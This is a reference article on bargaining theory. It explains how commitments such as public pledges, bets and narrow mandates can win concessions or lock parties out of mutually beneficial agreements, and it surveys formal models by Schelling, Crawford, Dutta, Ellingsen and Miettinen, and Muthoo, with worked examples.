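# Commitment and Lock-Out in Bargaining: How Early Commitments Foreclose Later Cooperative Agreements

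## What a bargaining commitment is and when it locks out an agreement

Bargaining is how parties settle the terms of an agreement when all would gain from agreeing but each prefers different terms. Examples include wage talks, tariff negotiations, the sale of a house, and the silent contest between two drivers who meet on a road wide enough for one. A commitment is an act that removes some of an agent's own future options or attaches a penalty to taking them. A union leader commits by publicly promising members a certain wage, and a buyer commits by sending an agent who has no authority to pay more than a fixed price. A commitment can force concessions from the other side, but it can also cause lock-out, the loss of an agreement that the parties could previously have reached. Lock-out sometimes leaves everyone worse off.

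The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its classic statement in a 1956 essay, which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled in 1993 that the idea came to him in graduate school. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations for the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, where he saw it continually in practice.

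### Dividing 100 units

Suppose Ann and Bob can divide 100 units of money in any way they both accept. If they fail to agree, which is called impasse or disagreement, neither gets anything. Each cares only about their own share. A demand is the share a party asks for, and two demands are incompatible when they add up to more than 100.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A move from impasse to an even split qualifies, and so does a move to 99 units for Ann and 1 for Bob. A move from 80 for Ann and 20 for Bob to an even split does not, though it may look fair, because Ann loses 30 units. Economists use the term to distinguish between shifting units from one party to the other and destroying them, both of which a bargaining tactic can do.

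The simplest formal model of such a division is the Nash demand game, from *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), in which both parties name their demands simultaneously. If Ann demands *x*, Bob demands *y*, and *x* + *y* is no more than 100, each receives what they demanded. If the sum is above 100, both receive nothing.

Theorists predict play in such a game by looking for a Nash equilibrium (here simply "equilibrium"), a combination of strategies in which each party's strategy is the best available against the other's. Myerson (2009) gives the usual justification in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one party would have a reason to do something else, and the prediction would fail.

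In the demand game this standard excludes very little. Crawford (2013) explains in the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* why every exact split is an equilibrium. With demands of 70 and 30, Ann gives up units for no benefit if she asks for less. If she asks for more, the demands become incompatible and she loses everything. The same is true for Bob, and the argument works equally well for 50 and 50 or for 99 and 1. Demands of 60 and 60 are not an equilibrium, because the best reply to a demand of 60 is 40, which earns 40 instead of nothing.

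So the parties face a coordination problem even when each knows everything about the other's preferences. Ann should ask for whatever Bob will leave her, but Bob is reasoning the same way about Ann. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "there is no resting place". At any division within the range, at least one party would have accepted less rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it.

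### Chicken

The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. It simplifies the problem by giving Ann and Bob two choices each, to hold out for 80 or to yield. If both yield, they split the money evenly. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob holds out | Bob yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann holds out** | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
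| **Ann yields** | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

Ann holding out while Bob yields is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. In a third equilibrium, each holds out with probability *p*. Holding out then earns 80(1 − *p*) on average, and yielding earns 20*p* + 50(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.6. Both then hold out in 36% of cases, and each earns 32 on average, well below the 50 each would get from an even split.

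The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2005), in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, used the same structure for two countries deciding whether to mobilise over a disputed territory. It judged the randomised equilibrium more plausible when no shared convention determines which country should give way. It also concluded that, for plausible values, the risk of war falls as the loser's payoff rises. The same holds for Ann and Bob. If the aggressive demand is 60, so that the party who yields gets 40, the probability of holding out drops to 0.2, impasse occurs in 4% of cases and the average payoff rises to 48.

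Myerson describes a harsher version in which two claimants want an asset worth 99, each loses 1 if they fight, and a claimant who defers gets nothing. In the randomised equilibrium, each claims with probability 0.99, so they fight about 98% of the time and the expected gain is zero for both. A coin toss by an accepted arbitrator would prevent these fights, because the loser of the toss would expect the winner to fight and would therefore prefer to defer. For Ann and Bob, a toss between 80/20 and 20/80 would be worth 50 to each, with no impasse. But both of them have to recognise the arbitrator, whereas commitment is a way for one party to decide the matter alone.

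### How binding oneself can be an advantage

Schelling's central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A person deciding alone can ignore an extra option, but in bargaining the option to concede is a liability, because the other side can wait for the concession. A party that visibly gives up the option leaves the other side to concede.

His best-known example is the sale of a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but announcing that limit achieves little because the seller knows he would pay more. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. His limit is now real, and he only has to show the seller the bet. A $1,000 forfeit would have done much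 less, since he would still gain from buying at any price below $19,000. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes the general point that commitments that are easy to reverse will not win large concessions.

The bet solves a problem of credibility. A commitment is credible if the other parties have good reason to believe that the committed party will keep it. Myerson explains that this belief is hard to create because a threat or promise is often valuable only for its influence on the other side. Once the other side has acted, carrying it out may only hurt the party that made it. Ann can say that she will refuse anything below 80, but if Bob then offers 50 and the only alternative is impasse, she will want to take the 50, and Bob can work that out beforehand.

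One device Schelling found for overcoming this in ordinary negotiations is the public pledge. Union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 an hour may persuade their members that the firm can pay $2, and even that negotiators who come back with less are incompetent. Management can then see that the officials would lose their positions if they settled low. National representatives do something similar when they stir up public opinion at home against any concession. The pledge is binding only if both the opening position and the final terms are public, so parties who both fear stalemate may agree to negotiate in private.

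A bargainer can also commit itself by sending a delegate with a narrow mandate. A board of directors can authorise its agent to pay at most $16,000. If the directors cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows this, the seller gains nothing by pressing the agent for more. A government that negotiates under limits set by its legislature can hold firm in the same way, provided that the legislature will not reconvene in time to change them. In all these cases the other side has to know about the restriction, because otherwise the bargainer loses flexibility and gains nothing in return.

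This may not describe actual diplomacy well. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling's writing is confined by microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War, and that it misrepresents the confrontations over Cuba and Vietnam on which he drew. This objection to his reading of particular crises does not refute the logic of the house sale, but it is a reason not to assume that governments under pressure see each other's limits as clearly as a seller sees a certified bet.

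Later theorists have narrowed the concept so that they can model it. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) defines a pre-commitment as an explicit choice to restrict one's own future actions. In the model in *Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg), a successful commitment obliges a party to reject any proposal that gives it less than a threshold it has set for itself. If Ann makes a binding demand for 80, she must reject every division that gives her less.

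### One binding demand and two

Suppose that Ann makes such a demand and Bob, who has made no commitment, sees it. Bob can accept 20 or get nothing, so he accepts 20 and Ann receives 80. Compared with an even split, Ann gains 30 and Bob loses 30, so the commitment redistributes the money without wasting any. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. There, if each party knows the lowest terms the other would accept, the first firm offer is accepted and the bargaining ends. In experiments, however, Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, found that subjects used one-sided commitments but took less with them than theory predicts.

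Ann's commitment avoids waste only if she has judged Bob's position correctly. If Bob can earn 30 elsewhere, her demand leaves him less than that, so he will refuse. Ann then gets nothing and Bob gets 30, although both would have done better with 60 for her and 40 for him. Schelling considers it a standing risk of the tactic that a party may commit to a demand the other cannot meet.

Now suppose Ann and Bob each make a binding demand for 60, and neither can earn anything elsewhere. The demands add up to 120, so every possible division leaves at least one of them with less than 60. That party must reject it, and both get nothing. Each would gladly drop to 40 after learning of the other's demand, but their commitments prevent it. Any division that gives both of them something would be a Pareto improvement. Neither was necessarily foolish to commit, because each may have done so before learning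 of the other's commitment, or may have counted on the chance that the other's attempt to commit would fail.

The two cases also clarify what the Nash demand game assumes. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) studies a model in which parties who have made incompatible demands may still back down, at a cost that rises with the amount they concede. If neither does, they make new demands in the next period. As the cost grows without limit, conceding stops being worthwhile, and the model becomes a demand game repeated until the demands are compatible. The one-shot demand game allows neither concessions nor further rounds.

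### A test for lock-out that harms everyone

Not every lock-out is a loss for all. Ann's binding demand for 80 locks out the even split, and she is glad of it. The following test picks out the cases in which everyone loses. It is this reference's own summary and not a standard definition from the literature. A commitment, or a set of them, causes lock-out that harms everyone when three things are true:

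1. Before the commitments, the parties could have reached an agreement that all of them prefer to the actual outcome.
2. The commitments removed that agreement, or removed some party's reason to sign it.
3. The parties could not undo the commitments cheaply in time.

The 80/20 division does not meet the test, because no other division of the 100 units is better for both. The two demands for 60 meet it if they are irrevocable.

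A commitment can remove an agreement or remove a party's reason to sign it, and the house sale can show both. Suppose the seller is bound to a minimum of $19,000, although she would have sold for $18,000 before. In incentive lock-out, the agreement stays possible, but some party no longer wants to join it. The buyer who has made the $5,000 bet is still free to sign at $18,000, but he no longer wants the house because it would cost him $23,000. In implementation lock-out, a party can no longer carry out the agreement at all. The agent with a ceiling of $16,000 cannot sign at $18,000, even if every director would now approve. A payment to the buyer might restore his incentive to sign, while the agent needs new authority.

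How easily a commitment can be undone often depends on whether the other side can reach a third party with the power to release it. Schelling points out that the seller could find the holder of the bet and offer a modest sum for the buyer's release. The $5,000 would only be a transfer from the buyer to the bet-holder, so the three of them together still gain from a sale. The bet binds firmly only if reaching whoever holds it is hard, for instance because the buyer has made bets with a large number of people. When a party has staked its reputation instead, there may be nobody to pay for a release. Schelling suggests finding an interpretation that lets the party concede and still claim to have kept its word. For example, a wage demand may be settled with fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly figure.

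Even so, Ann and Bob's shared interest in ending the deadlock may not be enough. Whoever gives way gets 40 and the other gets 60, so each has a reason to wait for the other. They are playing Chicken again, this time over whose commitment to cancel. Schelling concluded that two parties in this position may be quite unable to cooperate in undoing their commitments.

In a real case, the hardest part of the test to establish is that an agreement was within reach beforehand. Bargainers who have made no commitments can also fail to agree because each misjudged what the other would accept, as Ann and Bob do 36% of the time in the randomised equilibrium above. So when a negotiation fails after both sides have made public pledges, we can call it lock-out only if we have reason to think they would have settled without the pledges.

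## Why two rational bargainers commit to incompatible demands

If Ann and Bob both bind themselves to demanding 60 units, they get nothing, and each can see that danger before committing. Miettinen describes a general result from 2009 that when commitments cost nothing, always succeed and last forever, every equilibrium of the original bargain remains an equilibrium once the parties can commit. Ann and Bob could therefore still split the money evenly and avoid ending up with nothing.

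Economists who wanted to explain impasse between rational parties therefore built models in which a party that tries to commit does not know whether its commitment will hold. The party gambles that its own commitment will hold and the other side's will not. If both hold, the result is an impasse. The models differ in what makes a commitment hold, which affects how much the parties demand and whether they can avoid the risk of impasse.

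To simplify the arithmetic, we now treat the 100 units as a pie of size 1, so a demand of 0.6 means 60 units.

### When the cost of backing down is unknown

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) turned Schelling's informal argument into a two-stage game. Each party makes its demand before it knows its revocation cost, which is the loss it would suffer by backing down. A union leader who promises a raise, for example, may not yet know how angry the members will be if she settles for less.

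Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, rebuilt this model in a simpler form. If both sides back down, Crawford gives them a compromise fixed in advance, whereas in Dutta's version the compromise depends on what they demanded. The game runs as follows:

1. Ann and Bob name their demands simultaneously. If the demands are compatible, each receives their own demand plus half of anything left over.
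2. If the demands are incompatible, each learns their own revocation cost but not the other's. With probability *q* the cost is prohibitive, meaning more than the whole pie. Otherwise it is zero.
3. Each then sticks or concedes. A party that concedes alone gets what the other's demand leaves. If both concede, each gets what the other left plus half of the remainder. If both stick, neither gets anything.

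A party with a prohibitive cost always sticks to its demand. A party with zero cost may stick or concede, depending on the demands. Suppose that *q* is 0.2, that both demanded 0.6, and that Bob's cost is zero. If he concedes, he gets 0.4 when Ann sticks, which happens 20% of the time, and 0.5 when she concedes too, for an average of 0.48. If he sticks, he gets 0.6 in the 80% of cases in which she concedes, which also averages 0.48. He is therefore willing to concede, and so is Ann when her cost is zero. Each sticks only when the cost is prohibitive, and both do so in 4% of cases.

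Neither bargainer gains by changing their demand. Ann's demand of 0.6 earns her 0.48 on average, while a compatible demand of 0.4 would earn her only 0.4. If she demanded more than 0.6, she would leave Bob so little that he would stick to his demand even if backing down cost him nothing, and her average would drop to 0.32.

The same construction works for every *q* strictly between 0 and 1. Each side demands (1 + *q*)/2, and impasse has probability *q*². When *q* is 0.9, both demand 0.95 and fail to agree in 81% of cases. Neither retreats to a compatible demand, because such a demand could be at most 0.05, and a party that keeps demanding 0.95 expects 0.095.

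Dutta proves that every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse when *q* is below 1/2, so the parties cannot eliminate that risk by settling on a different equilibrium. To see why, suppose *q* is 0.2 and the parties start from an even split, but Ann raises her demand to 0.6 while Bob stays at 0.5.

| Ann's cost | Bob's cost | Probability | Result | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Prohibitive | 0.04 | Both stick | 0 |
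| Prohibitive | Zero | 0.16 | Bob concedes | 0.6 |
| Zero | Prohibitive | 0.16 | Ann concedes | 0.5 |
| Zero | Zero | 0.64 | Both concede | 0.55 |

Ann now averages 0.528, so she has a reason to abandon the even split. Bob could make the same calculation. With *q* at 0.8, the raise would hurt Ann, because both commitments would hold 64% of the time and she would average only 0.198. Crawford found that equilibria without impasse typically exist when *q* is high. So impasse is unavoidable when commitments are unlikely to hold, although it then happens less than a quarter of the time in the equilibrium with demands of (1 + *q*)/2.

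In politics, each side often learns how much the other would lose by backing down before either has to do so, so ignorance of those losses may not explain the conflict. Dutta's example is the Indian activist Anna Hazare, who demanded his own version of an anti-corruption bill. When he and the government took their positions, it was unclear which way public opinion would swing. Hazare then attracted huge support, so he would have lost his credibility with a large following if he had given in. Polls and rallies made this plain to everyone, and the government, which had less to lose, backed down.

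Making the costs public in this way does not remove the risk of impasse. For every *q*, Dutta finds an equilibrium in which both sides demand the entire pie and impasse again has probability *q*². When both costs are zero, one side has to give way, and the equilibrium depends on an arbitrary expectation about which side it will be. If Ann and Bob both expect Bob to give way whatever they demanded, he gains nothing by asking for less. The equilibrium exists even if both are certain to face the same cost. They then fail to agree whenever that cost is prohibitive, which has probability *q*, although Dutta's statement of the result gives *q*².

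### When chance decides whether a commitment holds

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) removes a committed party's option to back down. Before the talks, each party either waits or pays a small cost *c* to try to commit to some share. The attempt succeeds with probability *q*, in which case the party cannot accept less than that share. A party that waits, or whose attempt fails, remains free. If only one party is committed, the free party takes what is left. If both are free, they bargain normally, and in the example here they split the pie evenly.

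The solution uses iterated strict dominance, which removes every option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, then repeats with the options that remain. Miettinen points out that this method assumes less about the parties than equilibrium does. They need not predict each other's plans correctly, so long as each is rational and expects the other to reason the same way.

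Suppose that commitment attempts never fail, and that Ann is deciding whether to commit to half the pie. If Bob waits or commits to half, she gets half whether she commits or waits. If he commits to 0.6, she gets 0.4 by waiting, but committing causes an impasse. Committing never gets her a larger share than waiting does, and it lowers her payoff by *c*. For the same reason, she would not commit to less than half.

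Any commitment that Bob might still make is now for more than half. Ann's commitment to 0.6 would clash with all of them, just as a commitment to the whole pie would, and it would earn her less if Bob waited. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates the step that completes the elimination. Instead of committing to 0.6, Ann can commit to everything with probability 0.6 and wait with probability 0.4. Against a Bob who waits, this earns 0.8 on average instead of 0.6. Against a Bob who has committed, it earns at least as much as before and saves 40% of the cost. A similar mixture beats every other share between a half and the whole, so moderate demands disappear. Each party either waits or claims everything:

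| | Bob claims everything | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann claims everything** | −*c*, −*c* | 1 − *c*, 0 |
| **Ann waits** | 0, 1 − *c* | 0.5, 0.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, and its three equilibria are the outcomes that Ellingsen and Miettinen identify. In two of them, one party claims everything and the other waits. In the third, each claims everything with probability 1 − 2*c*. If *c* is 0.01, that probability is 0.98, so the parties reach an impasse 96% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of only 0.01. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), an earlier version of the work, concludes that the only viable alternative to conflict is a relationship in which one side has authority and takes all the surplus.

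Now let attempts fail with some probability. Moderate demands disappear for the same reasons, but the choice between waiting and claiming everything changes. If both parties claim everything, Ann gets the whole pie when only her attempt succeeds and half of it when both fail. Before paying *c*, she expects

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)²/2 = (1 − *q*²)/2.

If she waits while Bob claims everything, she gets half when his attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds, so her expected share is (1 − *q*)/2. Claiming everything is therefore better for her if *c* is less than the difference, *q*(1 − *q*)/2.

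| *q* | Impasse | One side takes all | Even split | Each expects if both claim | Ann expects if she waits | Claiming is better if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 32% | 64% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

If Bob waits, Ann has even more reason to claim everything, because doing so gains her *q*/2 − *c*. If *c* is small enough, she does better by claiming everything whatever Bob does, and the same is true for him. So both try to claim everything, and they reach an impasse with probability *q*².

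The possibility of failure gives a party a reason to resist an aggressive opponent. If commitments always succeed, Ann only loses *c* by resisting Bob's claim. If Bob's attempt may fail, making her own claim could get her everything instead of half when it does. If his attempt succeeds, she gets nothing whether or not she tried to commit, so she risks only *c*.

The result has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each party has an option that is better for it whatever the other does, and both do worse when both take that option. With *q* at 0.5, and before subtracting *c* from anyone who makes a claim, the payoffs are:

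| | Bob claims everything | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann claims everything** | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| **Ann waits** | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both bargainers would prefer the bottom-right cell to the top-left one, but neither will wait. An arbitrator's coin toss could prevent fights in Chicken, but it does not help here because the loser would expect the winner to claim everything and would still do better by making a claim too.

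A higher cost of committing would help both parties, however. With *q* at 0.5, a cost between 0.125 and 0.25 turns the game back into Chicken, because making a claim is then worthwhile only if the other party waits. Above 0.25, neither makes a claim and they split the pie evenly. The conflict result therefore requires a low cost, and a very low one when commitments are very reliable. At *q* = 0.99, both parties claim everything only if *c* is below 0.00495, about 0.5% of the pie, and they then fail to agree 98% of the time. Miettinen concedes that nearly perfect commitment power is about as implausible as the perfect kind.

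By the test for lock-out, the impasses in this model harm both parties. They could have had the even split by waiting, but their two commitments ruled it out, and nobody can undo them. When one side takes all, by contrast, the winner is glad to have tried to commit. Even so, before they knew who would succeed, both parties would have preferred a ban on commitments.

### Why a larger demand should be harder to win

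In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, an attempt to claim the whole pie is as likely to succeed as an attempt to claim 0.6 of it. Dutta objects that if backing down is a choice, Bob will do it only when what Ann leaves him is worth more than his revocation cost. If Ann demands 0.6, she leaves him 0.4, so he may concede at any cost below 0.4. If she demands 0.9, she leaves him 0.1, and he will stick to his own demand at any cost above 0.1. Ann therefore strengthens Bob's commitment and weakens her own by asking for more.

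In a preliminary draft, Dutta (2011) stated the objection more sharply. It is easy to imagine something that forces a party to stick to its demand, but it is not clear what would force a party to back down with a fixed probability, regardless of what the other side does. If both have low revocation costs and Ann sees Bob conceding, she wants to stick. Dutta attributes the ease with which the model produces impasse to this unusual device. One possible reply is that a failed attempt does not force anyone to concede, because in Miettinen's later description a party whose attempt fails enters the talks uncommitted. That makes the even split after two failures more natural, but it does not explain why the size of a demand should have no effect on whether the attempt succeeds.

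Dutta then works out what happens when it does have an effect. Revocation costs can now take any value from zero to some maximum above 1. After making incompatible demands, the parties observe the costs with a very small error.

In the first case, both bargainers face the same unknown cost of conceding. Suppose Ann demands 0.7 and Bob demands 0.6, so that before this cost Ann would get 0.4 by conceding and Bob would get 0.3. If the cost is above 0.4, both stick. If it is between 0.3 and 0.4, Ann concedes because she still gains by doing so, while Bob would lose. Below 0.3, either could gain by conceding, and without further information the game would again be Chicken. The small error in each bargainer's observation of the cost determines who concedes. When Ann observes a cost just under 0.3, Bob may have observed one above 0.3 and be sure to stick, so conceding is safer for her. Bob can predict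 this, so he sticks at slightly lower costs too, and the same reasoning applies at successively lower costs down to zero.

The party with the clearly larger demand is therefore the only one that concedes. Ann would have done better to ask for 0.4 at the start and avoid the revocation cost. If the two demands had been high but nearly equal, one party would have gained by asking for less and leaving the other to concede. So no incompatible pair of demands is an equilibrium, and impasse disappears whatever the distribution of the common cost. The proof covers only parties who choose their demands without randomising, and it depends on the small error in observation. Without that error, Dutta constructs a case in which both parties demand 0.75 and reach an impasse 10% of the time.

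When the two costs are independent, an even split is an equilibrium and no equilibrium involves impasse if high costs are also sufficiently likely. For every level of cost, the chance of exceeding it must be at least as great as if all values up to the maximum were equally likely. Since the maximum is above 1, backing down must then cost more than half the pie on average.

High costs discourage a greedy demand. For example, suppose all costs from 0 to 1.25 are equally likely, and Ann raises her demand from 0.5 to 0.6 while Bob stays at 0.5. They now reach an impasse whenever her cost is above 0.5 and his is above 0.4, which happens about 41% of the time. She gains at most 0.1 when the raise succeeds and loses 0.5 when it leads to impasse.

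If high costs are rare, Dutta's guarantee fails. In a computed example with costs averaging about 0.12, both parties demand 0.5985 and can fail to agree, but only if both costs exceed 0.4015. Under the distribution Dutta uses, this happens about once in 100,000 cases. Nearly all the waste in this example is the cost that one side incurs by backing down.

### The assumption that carries the result

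These models all include uncertain commitments, but some predict frequent impasse and others almost none because they differ in how a larger demand affects the chance of success. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a larger demand never lowers that chance, so both sides claim the whole pie. In Crawford's model, where backing down costs either nothing or a prohibitive amount, a larger demand lowers it only beyond a certain point. When *q* is 0.2 and Bob demands half, Ann can raise her demand to about 0.67 before he would hold to his even if backing down cost him nothing. Both parties use this room to ask for more, so their demands are incompatible but short of the whole pie. In Dutta's model with intermediate costs, every increase makes the other side a little less likely to concede, which is usually enough to keep demands compatible.

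The models also lead to opposite conclusions about strong commitments. If chance determines whether a commitment succeeds, impasse becomes more frequent as commitments become more reliable. If success depends on how much a bargainer would lose by backing down, and that loss can take intermediate values, a high expected loss can prevent impasse by making a greedy demand too risky.

Which description is better depends on why commitments fail in a particular setting. A union leader's public pledge fits Dutta's account, since what she would lose by settling depends on her supporters, and management will compare its own losses with the offer on the table. A delegate's narrow mandate may be closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's account, because whether a legislature passes the mandate before the talks open could depend mostly on its calendar and little on the amount demanded. Miettinen accepts that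 anyone who applies the model should explain why success is uncertain in their case. Crawford also considered bargainers who treat the chance of success as fixed, whatever they demand. If real negotiators think this way, they may make extreme demands even where success does depend on the amount.

The prediction of impasse also requires each side to choose without seeing the other's attempt. With *q* at 0.8, if Ann knew that Bob was attempting to commit to only 0.6, she would expect 0.42 from waiting and 0.244 from claiming everything, so she would wait. Bob could then gain by moderating his demand, but he has no reason to do so when Ann cannot see it.

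Commitments must also last. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) model two parties who take turns making proposals. Before each round, both can commit to a minimum share, but the commitments expire when the round ends. Committing lowers a party's payoff, and if Ann proposes first, she has no reason to do it. Her best proposal is to give Bob the share he has committed to, as long as she prefers that to waiting another round. Bob therefore commits to the largest share she would still concede, and they agree at once. Ann gets about 0.47 and Bob about 0.53 if both value a unit in the next round at 0.9 of a unit now, committing barely lowers their payoffs, and the talks can last for many rounds. Miettinen and Perea add that waste would return if the parties expected commitments to bind in later rounds.

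The prospects for agreement are better when commitments are weak. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur studies parties who may well be free to compromise later. As both parties' commitment power goes to zero, all equilibria approach the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that divides the whole pie according to the parties' preferences and bargaining power.

Finally, the parties must have no stake in the precedent that a bargain sets. In Pei's model, they divide a new pie in every period, and if neither commits, they repeat the last division they achieved. Waiting is then worse than committing to half, because if Ann waits, Bob can claim everything and make that the starting point for the next period. Committing to half protects both her present share and her future position. Pei shows that when the parties are patient and committing carries only a small penalty,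 there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period and little of the surplus is lost. But the parties could also end up in other equilibria in which much of it is lost.

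## Commitments that can be withdrawn at a price

In most of the models above, Ann and Bob risk an impasse because each chooses a demand without knowing whether the other's commitment will hold. Suppose instead that both know from the start how much each would lose by backing down. They can then predict who would back down if their demands clashed, and choose demands that don't clash.

A commitment is partial if a party can revoke it but loses something by doing so. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of two governments that dispute a piece of territory and make public demands before the talks. An unelected government may lose almost nothing by backing down, while a minority government in a strong democracy may lose a great deal. The unelected government is therefore more likely to retreat, and the minority government can expect the better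 deal. The more a party would lose by revoking its commitment, the larger the share it can expect.

Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, proves this in a game with one round of demands. If the demands are incompatible, the parties use the Nash bargaining solution, dividing the pie to maximise the product of their payoffs after revocation costs. When these costs are proportional to the amount conceded, at rates *k*ᴬ for Ann and *k*ᴮ for Bob, Ann's equilibrium share is (1 + *k*ᴬ)/(2 + *k*ᴬ + *k*ᴮ). With rates of 3 and 1, she demands two thirds and he demands one third. If she demanded 0.7 instead, the compromise would give her about 0.68, but a revocation cost of 0.06 would leave her with 0.62.

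Ann and Bob therefore agree at once, and neither has to back down. But Muthoo warns that governments with large revocation costs may end up in a stalemate. This can't happen in the formal model, because each side knows the other's revocation cost and correctly predicts its demand, so the warning applies mainly to governments that misjudge each other.

### How a greedy demand commits the other side

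Muthoo uses a formula to settle what happens after a clash, whereas Dutta lets the parties decide. In Dutta's repeated game, each period runs as follows:

1. Ann and Bob name their demands simultaneously. If the demands are compatible, each receives what they asked for.
2. If the demands add up to 1 + *d*, each chooses whether to stick or to accept what the other's demand leaves. Accepting means conceding *d*, which costs an extra *kd*.
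3. If both stick, they make new demands in the next period. Asking for less then carries no penalty, but a unit received one period later is worth only *δ* units now.

Let *k* be 2 and *δ* be 0.9 for both parties, and suppose they are about to agree on 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob. If Bob raises his demand to 0.22, the excess *d* is 0.02 and backing down costs either of them 0.04. If both stick, they expect to agree on the original division in the next period, which is worth 0.72 to Ann and 0.18 to Bob now. Their payoffs are:

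| | Bob accepts | Bob sticks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann accepts** | 0.74, 0.16 | 0.74, 0.22 |
| **Ann sticks** | 0.80, 0.16 | 0.72, 0.18 |

Bob does better by sticking to his commitment, whatever Ann does. Ann knows this and accepts, because 0.74 is more than the 0.72 she would get by waiting. Bob gains 0.02, so the 80/20 division is not an equilibrium.

Bob's position is strong because Ann demanded so much. Her demand leaves him so little that a delay hardly hurts him, so he would rather wait than pay to accept it. Ann would lose a lot from a delay, so she would rather pay the small cost of conceding. In general, Bob sticks if *kd* is more than he would lose by waiting, which is 0.1 times his share. Ann accepts if (1 + *k*)*d* is less than 0.1 times hers. At 80/20, any *d* between 0.01 and about 0.027 satisfies both conditions. At 60/40, the two limits meet at 0.02, and Bob can no longer force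 a concession.

The possible agreements therefore range from 40/60 to 60/40. Within this range, a small increase in one party's demand may produce a game of Chicken. Dutta sustains these agreements by assuming that the parties expect whoever raised their demand to back down.

The range moves in favour of a party whose revocation cost or patience increases:

| Ann's *k* | Bob's *k* | Ann's *δ* | Bob's *δ* | Ann's possible shares |
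|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.488 to 0.512 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.704 to 0.718 |

These figures apply to what Dutta calls renegotiation-proof equilibria, in which the parties never follow a course of play when both would prefer another that they would follow elsewhere in the same equilibrium. Dutta associates these equilibria with bargainers who know each other well, and the parties in them always agree immediately. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) earlier found the same ranges for a single round of bargaining, except that patience plays no role there.

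### Very high revocation costs

The last two rows of the table show that high costs on both sides leave little doubt about the division. As the costs grow without limit, the ratio of Ann's share to Bob's approaches

(*k*ᴬ/*k*ᴮ) × (1 − *δ*ᴮ)/(1 − *δ*ᴬ).

With equal patience and equal costs, they split the pie evenly. With costs in the ratio 50 to 20, Ann gets about 0.714.

When payoffs are not just shares of the pie, the same ratio applies to the payoffs. Dutta shows that the outcome approaches the Kalai bargaining solution, which gives the parties the largest possible payoffs in a fixed proportion. For example, suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100 chips, each worth $3 to Ann and $1 to Bob. They are equally patient and lose the same amount for each chip they concede. The Kalai solution gives Ann 25 chips and Bob 75, so that each gets $75, whereas the Nash bargaining solution would give them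 50 chips each. Per chip, Ann loses three times as much as Bob from delay but the same amount from backing down, so Bob can hold out for more.

This result requires that the parties have at least some room to concede. If they can't concede at all, any division can be an equilibrium, and so can an endless impasse in which both always demand the whole pie. When conceding is possible but carries a large penalty, a party with a small share can raise its demand slightly, and the other will concede to avoid a delay. Only divisions close to the Kalai solution can then be equilibria, provided that the parties agree without delay.

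### Impasse that ends in agreement

Strangers may not coordinate so well. Dutta also considers parties whose behaviour can depend on the date and the current demands but not on earlier demands. They may be deadlocked for several periods because each expects the other to be unreasonable until a certain date.

With *k* at 2 and *δ* at 0.9, Ann and Bob can, in equilibrium, both demand the whole pie for six periods and then split it evenly. At the start, half a pie after six periods is worth about 0.27 to each. Ann could end the impasse by asking for less, but Bob would accept only if she asked for no more than about 0.24, so she prefers to wait. If the impasse were due to last seven periods, waiting would be worth only 0.239 to each. Ann could then ask for 0.25, and Bob would accept the remaining 0.75 because he would keep 0.25 after the 0.5 cost of conceding. Both would gain, so a seven-period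 impasse is not an equilibrium.

Higher revocation costs make longer impasses possible. If *k* is 20, Ann and Bob can hold out for 22 periods, by which time half the pie is worth about 0.05 to each. So high revocation costs, which almost guarantee an even split between bargainers who know each other, can leave strangers with almost nothing.

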